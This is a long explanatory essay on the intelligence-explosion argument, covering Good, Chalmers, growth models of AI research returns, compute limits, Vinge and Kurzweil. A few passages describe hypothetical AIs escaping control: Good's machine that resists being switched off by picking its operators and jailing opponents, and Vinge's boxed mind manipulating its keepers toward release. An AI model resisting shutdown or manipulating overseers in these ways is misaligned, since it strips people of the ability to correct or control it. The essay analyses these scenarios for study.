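# The intelligence explosion in singularitarian, AI-risk and accelerationist thought

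## What is the intelligence explosion argument?

The intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design better machines and continues because each improved machine is a better designer than the last. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German ciphers with Alan Turing in the Second World War, gave the idea its name and standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). At the time, programmers had only recently got computers to play draughts and prove simple theorems in geometry.

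Several groups have since built on his argument, and they draw different conclusions from it. Singularitarians expect greater-than-human intelligence and think people should work to bring it about well. Their name comes from the Singularity described by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that its essence was superhuman minds, not just faster ordinary progress. AI-risk writers hold that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Singularity Institute, an early research group in this camp, traced the danger to competition for scarce resources rather than to malice in the machines. The British philosopher Nick Land sees the intelligence explosion as the destiny of capitalism, which he describes as locked with technology in a process that produces intelligence and escapes human control. Effective accelerationism,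 or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022, urges faster AI development through markets.

Discussions of the intelligence explosion share some vocabulary. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop that drives the explosion, in which an AI system improves itself or creates a better successor, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. This is a case of *positive feedback*, in which a process's output strengthens the process. A thermostat uses negative feedback, since warmth switches the heater off. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff hard if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years. The slang term for a hard takeoff inside a single project is "foom".

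### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

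Half of Good's argument is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at designing machines. But his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow skips a step. A machine that designs better than humans can build something better than humans could have built, but that may not be better than the machine itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010), the fullest academic treatment of the argument. He reasons that if humans built the first such machine, then a machine that can surpass the best human design can also surpass its own, and the same holds for its successor. Even with this step added, the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and an explosion requires improvements that stay large and come quickly.

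Good also had to explain how anyone would reach ultraintelligence. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden remarked on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a human-level machine would be a bad bargain, but he thought it fairly probable that doubling the budget would produce one above human level. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he argues that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce one equal to the baby Newton. Its makers would then educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

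These are guesses about cost, and Good admitted to speculating. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and prove "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and translating languages, in which case the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred human geniuses. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed. His dates have not held up. The 1962 essay gave 1978, and in 1965 he gave a better-than-even chance before the century ended.

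### Survival or extinction

Good's 1965 paper contains both the hope and the fear that later divided the camps. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good later tries to estimate the machine's value. He takes an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggests a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the machine. He adds that this value could be positive or negative, because the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

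Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture that IBM printed as a research report, Good (1959) imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that designs a better one. An "explosion" follows, people no longer need to work, and the outcome is either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. In 1959 Good proposed giving the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1965 he was counting on a docile machine to explain how to control it. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because people would need the machine to be docile before they had its instructions for making it so.

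The 1959 report also contains an early theory of hard takeoff. Good supposed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it neared a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. The 1962 concession about fantastically useful machines with only modest intelligence is hard to reconcile with this conjecture. If useful machines arrive early, people have more warning.

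Others had similar ideas before Good. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by the AI-risk writer Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying in 1949 that, above a critical level of complexity, automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. It also quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage.

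The best-known account of Good's later views comes from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had submitted when he received a computing award in 1998. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his sentence about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called human beings lemmings.

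The account rests on one document, a note that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Barrat believes that only Pendleton knew of the note. He prints a passage from it rather than the full text, and it does not seem to have been published independently. The passage does quote the 1965 paper correctly, including a remark about man building the deus ex machina in his own image, and there is no particular reason to doubt that Good wrote it.

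Good warned of the dangers of machine intelligence decades before the U-turn that Barrat dates to 1998. Barrat says that IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1960 and that the idea of the explosion came two years later, but Good's IBM report of June 1959 already mentions both the explosion and the extermination of the human race. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the machine's dangers. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he explained that switching off the power might not work because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or jailed.

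The odds he gave seem to have changed, along with the part that rivalry between nations played in them. In 1962 he imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge, a possible route to world government. By 1998 he saw the rivalry as the reason nobody could stop.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Good's paragraph is so compressed that a doubter can hardly tell what to deny. Chalmers rewrote it as a chain of premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the chain breaks:

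1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. If it does, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is deliberately cautious compared with the forecasts of Good or Vinge. Every premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to forbid the research. He does not count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the argument trivially true.

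Chalmers rests his claim that human-level AI will exist, which he calls the equivalence premise, mainly on brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, and engineers can eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation is a human-level AI. Philosophers who think such a copy would lack real understanding can accept this, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. This argument is weaker because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, evolution might almost never produce intelligence, and the rare creatures that did evolve it would still find that it had happened to them. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give evolution a secondary role.

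The extension premise, the step from human-level to greater-than-human AI, needs an *extendible method*, meaning a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more of it. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because improving it only makes the copy of the brain more faithful. Programs and learning algorithms look extendible, since engineers routinely improve both. To reject this step, a sceptic would have to hold that humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to run out exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, though he does not rule them out.

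The amplification premise, that greater-than-human AI will lead to superintelligence, is Good's own contribution, and most of the dispute is about it. Chalmers presents it as a proof by induction. If each generation of AI, starting with the first that is smarter than its creator, can build a successor smarter than itself by at least some fixed amount, then enough generations will produce superintelligence. This condition depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

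The argument could fail in several ways. Intelligence might have an upper limit, cleverer systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its parent, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains start at 10 per cent and halve with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to the proof. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each step to be at least the fixed amount, which is correct but means that the argument depends entirely on the proportionality thesis. Determining which series real research resembles requires growth equations and data, which neither Good nor Chalmers provided.

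Some critics reject the idea that intelligence is a single thing measurable on a scale. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need this assumption. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. He adds that the self-improvement loop need not start from human level. A system much less intelligent than a person overall, but good at improving systems like itself, could in principle start it. This version is more useful because it turns a question about minds in general into one about which skills can be used to improve themselves and which other abilities rise with them.

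A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. By his count, about four wholeheartedly expected an explosion, another eleven or so leaned that way, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were deeply sceptical. Only three of the deeply sceptical commentaries addressed his premises in detail.

### Speed, feedback and control

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that intelligence can be used to make more intelligence, in a feedback process. Readers often also assume that technical progress in general is speeding up and that the feedback process will pass beyond human control. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

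Progress could speed up without any machine designing a smarter one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who did most to develop Good's idea, insists that such a speed-up is different from an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the example of a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which firms run software copies of scanned human brains as workers. The model economy doubles in size in a matter of months, although nobody in it is smarter than people are now.

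Positive feedback can be slow and stay under control. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While that number was below one, the reaction levelled off each time Fermi drew the absorbing rod out a little further. At 1.0006 it sustained itself, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. He kept control throughout, helped by the small share of neutrons that uranium releases late. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

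Humans could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. The machine in Good's 1970 passage picks its own operators and arranges their pay. To do this it needs cunning and a motive, but it does not have to build a successor.

Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as an analogy for AI. He notes that the comparison would mislead because uranium does not try to push the control rod back out. A system that plans might treat a control rod as an obstacle to get around. Whether it did so would depend on its goals, and according to what AI-risk writers call the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore refuses to call even a hard takeoff good or bad in itself.

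## When would self-improvement run away, and when would it slow down?

Good's conclusion depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Suppose a machine does design work 10 per cent faster than its maker did. It will design its successor in less time than its own design took only if the successor takes less than 10 per cent more work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that people, and the system itself, put into improving it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to get results from that effort. Once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.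 If recalcitrance rises steeply enough, growth dies away. The formula gives no way to find out how recalcitrance behaves at or above human level.

Yudkowsky had asked the same question a year earlier, in terms of returns on "cognitive reinvestment". If an AI puts mental work into improving itself, how much more mental work can it do as a result, and is that enough to drive another round of improvement? He wanted each side in the debate to write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could prove some of the curves wrong.

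The most pessimistic curve Yudkowsky describes comes from computer science, where many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. On this curve, an AI that puts in work w gets back only the natural logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 and trying again gives 6.915, and further rounds barely change the figure. In the world he imagines to go with this curve, engineers can build an artificial John von Neumann, but millions of such machines achieve little more than one, and raising people is cheaper.

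A more moderate view is based on the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. On this view, AI speeds growth up gradually, because no single AI contributes more than a small share of all research. Yudkowsky attributes something like this view to Hanson, his chief opponent on the question, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

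Yudkowsky begins his case for an explosion with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. An AI could also reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

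In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains why past growth is a poor guide. The products of evolution, such as cats and dinosaurs, hardly ever changed how evolution works, and the rare exceptions, such as sex, began new epochs. People invented science, but they still think with the brains that the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would be the first designer able to improve the mind that does the designing. This difference is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it also weakens his evidence from evolution, which is a record of blind selection that ends at the human level. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is analogical and calls his short version of the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified.

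### A simple growth model

People who study AI have borrowed economists' standard model of diminishing returns to research. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a given stock of computers can do when running it. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers never grows, research effort rises in proportion to A.

The model makes two deductions from this. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so the pace of progress rises with effort only to the power λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no duplication. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, and β (beta) measures how quickly. If effort stayed constant, the growth rate of A would halve β times for every doubling of A. Putting these together gives:

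growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and the loop runs away. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The dividing line is r = 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research and is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far.

To see how much small differences matter, set β = 1. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, go as follows:

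| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | The tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 months | about 9 days |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 months | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | about 20 months | about 3.5 months |

At r = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight months. No real process does this, so the model must fail before then. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes longer than the last, but ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, still take less than two years. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the timing also depends on the individual values of λ and β. With λ = 1 instead of β = 1, ten doublings take about 6.3 months at r = 1.2 and about 25 months at r = 0.8.

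The model leaves out tasks that only people can do, experiments that use up computing time, and the months it takes to train a new system. It treats r as a constant and represents software with a single number, so enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. It also ignores growth in the supply of chips, which would speed up improvement, and any decision by people to stop.

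### What researchers have estimated

Estimating r doesn't require automated researchers, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to several fields. The best study they found, by the research group Epoch AI, covers image recognition and measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also made a crude estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, by comparing efficiency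 gains of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and degrees. They advise readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

Their overall guess for r is 1 to 4. This comes from raising the measured figures, perhaps up to doubling them for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps doubling them again for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and an explosion on fixed hardware would not have that help. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

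Eth and Davidson also show how fast progress could be without an explosion. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including gains from better chips and bigger budgets.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that one number can describe software. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. In this account, self-improvement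 runs away only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, so the workforce of automated researchers never grows.

Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, averaged with figures for training. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and laboratory staff at 0.86, so the returns are 1.07. He measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete in half of attempts, according to the non-profit METR. This gives returns of 3.45 if research work is spread across short and long tasks in the same way as METR's test tasks, an assumption nobody can yet check. Because its returns are lower, efficiency is the more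 likely obstacle.

He also collects earlier estimates of r, including those of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025). Their ranges are not all of the same statistical kind, but they show how little separates the two outcomes:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
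| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields, fixed hardware | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | running AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the ranges but one include 1. The exception is the range for language models, the most relevant technology, but it too comes from a period of fast-growing hardware. When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, 49 per cent produced an explosion. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

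Knowing that r is above 1 is not enough to tell how large the explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden simulated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

### Would the computers run short?

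AI research needs computers to run experiments as well as researchers to design them. If the automated researchers multiply while the number of computers stays the same, most of them may end up waiting for a machine. This compute-bottleneck objection is the most serious one to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether self-improvement runs away depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of computing with more thinking. If it is above 1, an explosion still requires r above 1. If it is below 1, extra thinkers add less and less, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill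 and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the value r must exceed depends on how much computing contributes to research. If computing counts for half, r has to be above 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how far the laboratories shifted towards it. The estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking can readily replace computing. But models also grew, and the cost of an experiment close to the size of the best model rose faster than wages. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from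 zero, at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of these answers is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices another way. They call that result qualitatively similar, although it is on the unfavourable side of their own dividing line.

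Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers might waste fewer runs by catching bugs beforehand and stopping an experiment once the result is clear. They might also work on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

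How far these replies succeed depends on the size of the experiments that progress requires. If researchers can keep learning from systems of a fixed ability, better software helps, because those systems take less compute to train. If they need experiments near the size of the current best model, better software doesn't help, because it makes the experiments and the best model more powerful in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu point out that small experiments don't change their conditions for runaway improvement either, unless AI researchers keep getting better at drawing conclusions from them. Eth and Davidson concede that some past progress may have come from easy discoveries available at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out if the hardware stopped growing.

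Training time is a related obstacle, since the most powerful systems take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, they could train a system ten times larger in effective terms in a third of the time. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Eth and Davidson leave open whether r could stay above 1 while developers give up some improvement for speed.

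### How far could it go?

Any explosion would end at some physical limit, and the distance to that limit would determine the explosion's size. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that better software could multiply the useful work from a given amount of computing by about ten trillion (10¹³).

They start from a human lifetime of learning, which they put at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They guessed that training GPT-6, then a future system, would take 10²⁹. If an operation in a machine is worth as much as one in a brain, software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching people. They then multiply this by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹², because people spend little of their lives studying, learn from poor material and have brains shaped by blind evolution under biological constraints. The midpoint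 of their estimates for the total gain is 10¹³. They call the work a rough research note, and most of the total comes from the second step, for which they have the least evidence.

Better chips could multiply computing power by about 100 within the current technology, and by about a million in total if engineers approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Making more chips and running them on solar power on Earth could multiply it by another 100,000. These gains require laboratories and factories, so they would arrive more slowly than new software.

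A factor of 10¹³ is about 43 doublings. In the simple model, if r stayed at 1.2, all of them together would take less than eight times as long as the first. But r must fall to zero at the limit, where no amount of research produces any improvement. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above the level of the first fully automated researchers, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. An explosion would begin to slow when r dropped below 1, before the limit, but nobody knows where that would happen.

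In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors says he set the simulation's limits by asking various people how much efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain, then having others review the result. He accepts that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range he simulated, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

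### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that no mind is intelligent in general. A mind is good at dealing with a particular body and surroundings, and its surroundings limit what it can achieve. He wrote that most people with exceptionally high IQs do not accomplish exceptional things, and that a child who grows up without human company does not become a capable adult. He thought most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions, so a single machine with a better brain could not outdo the civilisation that made it.

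Chollet added that civilisation is already a self-improving system, since science produces tools that improve science. He claimed that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the resources devoted to science have grown exponentially. Each improvement exposes some other bottleneck, and larger groups of researchers spend more of their time keeping up with one another.

Yudkowsky answered the claim about surroundings in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that people take the brain for granted because it is always there, and talk as though a rule such as testing ideas by experiment contributed as much as the brain that follows it, even though teaching chimpanzees the rule would achieve little. Chollet's claim about a single machine also does not address newer versions of the argument. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a leading model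 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. The copies could divide up their work and build on earlier results as human researchers do, though they would have to share a limited number of machines.

The claim about linear progress is harder to dismiss. It matches the pessimistic curve in Yudkowsky's report, where each doubling of effort yields only one more equal step. Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months does not refute it, because efficiency could double twice a year while the discoveries made with the software grow by even steps. Whitfill and Wu make a similar distinction in a footnote. They say that explosive growth in the quality of algorithms implies at least an explosion in the number of AIs a laboratory can run, but implies an explosion in their intelligence only if intelligence keeps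 rising without limit as the effective computing used in training grows.

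## What did Vinge and Kurzweil mean by the Singularity?

Good wrote about machines designing machines but said little about the world that would follow. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, described that world in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He began the abstract, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and added that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

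### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhumanly intelligent being. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he committed himself to a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

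Vinge expected progress to speed up for the same reason it did when humans appeared. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every variation in the real world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people left the animals, and they could create still more intelligent minds in less time. Vinge quoted Good's argument but added that Good had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that the machine he described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

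Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our old models must be discarded". He had seen the problem among his fellow science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word "singularity" in the 1950s for the effect of ever-accelerating technology, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

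Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons do much more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work. But he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument works well against a ban by one country. He asserted that progress would continue even if every government feared the result, but he did not consider whether governments could enforce a ban on one another.

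Vinge also doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up and use its results safely, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. In ten years the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release, while only about five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be different in kind, because speed alone is not enough: a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. He also considered building in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but he thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour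 the more dangerous machines.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might keep other minds of roughly human intelligence for chores, and some of these might be so single-minded that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. Vinge remembered Good proposing that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Vinge called this a wonderful idea, but he admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it, and he could not find where Good had written it.

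Vinge placed his hopes in what he called intelligence amplification, making people more intelligent through better tools and closer links to computers. He thought this would be much easier than AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, connecting nerves to silicon, and using the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the last of these might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

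Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route to the Singularity, but he conceded that he could not show it was. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and because evolution has taught humans to see competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be gentler. Even the best outcome troubled him. People might become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows, but a mind that never grew would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might feel little for the person it had once been. He wrote that the new era fitted "many of our happiest dreams" from one angle and looked much like his worst case from another. Despite his optimism, he would be more comfortable watching it from a thousand years away than from twenty.

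### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a much larger public with his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He had set out the theory behind it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he argued that technology continues biological evolution, and that both are positive feedback processes in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. He held that the pace of change doubles every decade, though people expect it to stay constant. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure credits each decade with the speed reached at its end, whereas a rate that doubled smoothly every ten years would give about 15,000.

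His main evidence was how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought, measured across 49 calculators and computers. He found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as the technology nears its limits, but each time another took over: relays replaced mechanical calculators, and vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

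He also offered a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is total spending on computing:

V = a × W

rate of increase of W = b × N × V

If spending, N, is constant, knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. In the model that economists apply to AI software, this amounts to assuming that the returns to research, r, are exactly 1. Kurzweil then let N grow exponentially too, so the growth rate also rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. His equations do give this result, but the solution he printed contains an error. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The acceleration comes entirely from spending, which he takes as given, and nothing in the model changes when computers become better designers than people.

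Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data and extended it. He estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his curve, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains together around 2049. He said that hardware alone would not be enough. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, first by scanning thin slices of frozen brains and, from about 2030, by using robots the size of blood cells.

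The economist John Quiggin, a long-standing sceptic, reprinted his 2005 review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). The review identifies Moore's Law as the key to Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil argued that computing had already outlived four earlier technologies, but four replacements are weak evidence for a law. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, because if one doubling takes fourteen years, the next seven, and so on, infinitely many fit into twenty-eight years.

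Kurzweil's 2001 curve never reaches infinity, and he said that growth rates would remain finite. But on that curve, a thousand-dollar computer in 2100 would perform more than 10⁵⁸ calculations per second. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit implies that the machine would need more power than a hundred billion Suns produce. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century.

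### Merging with machines

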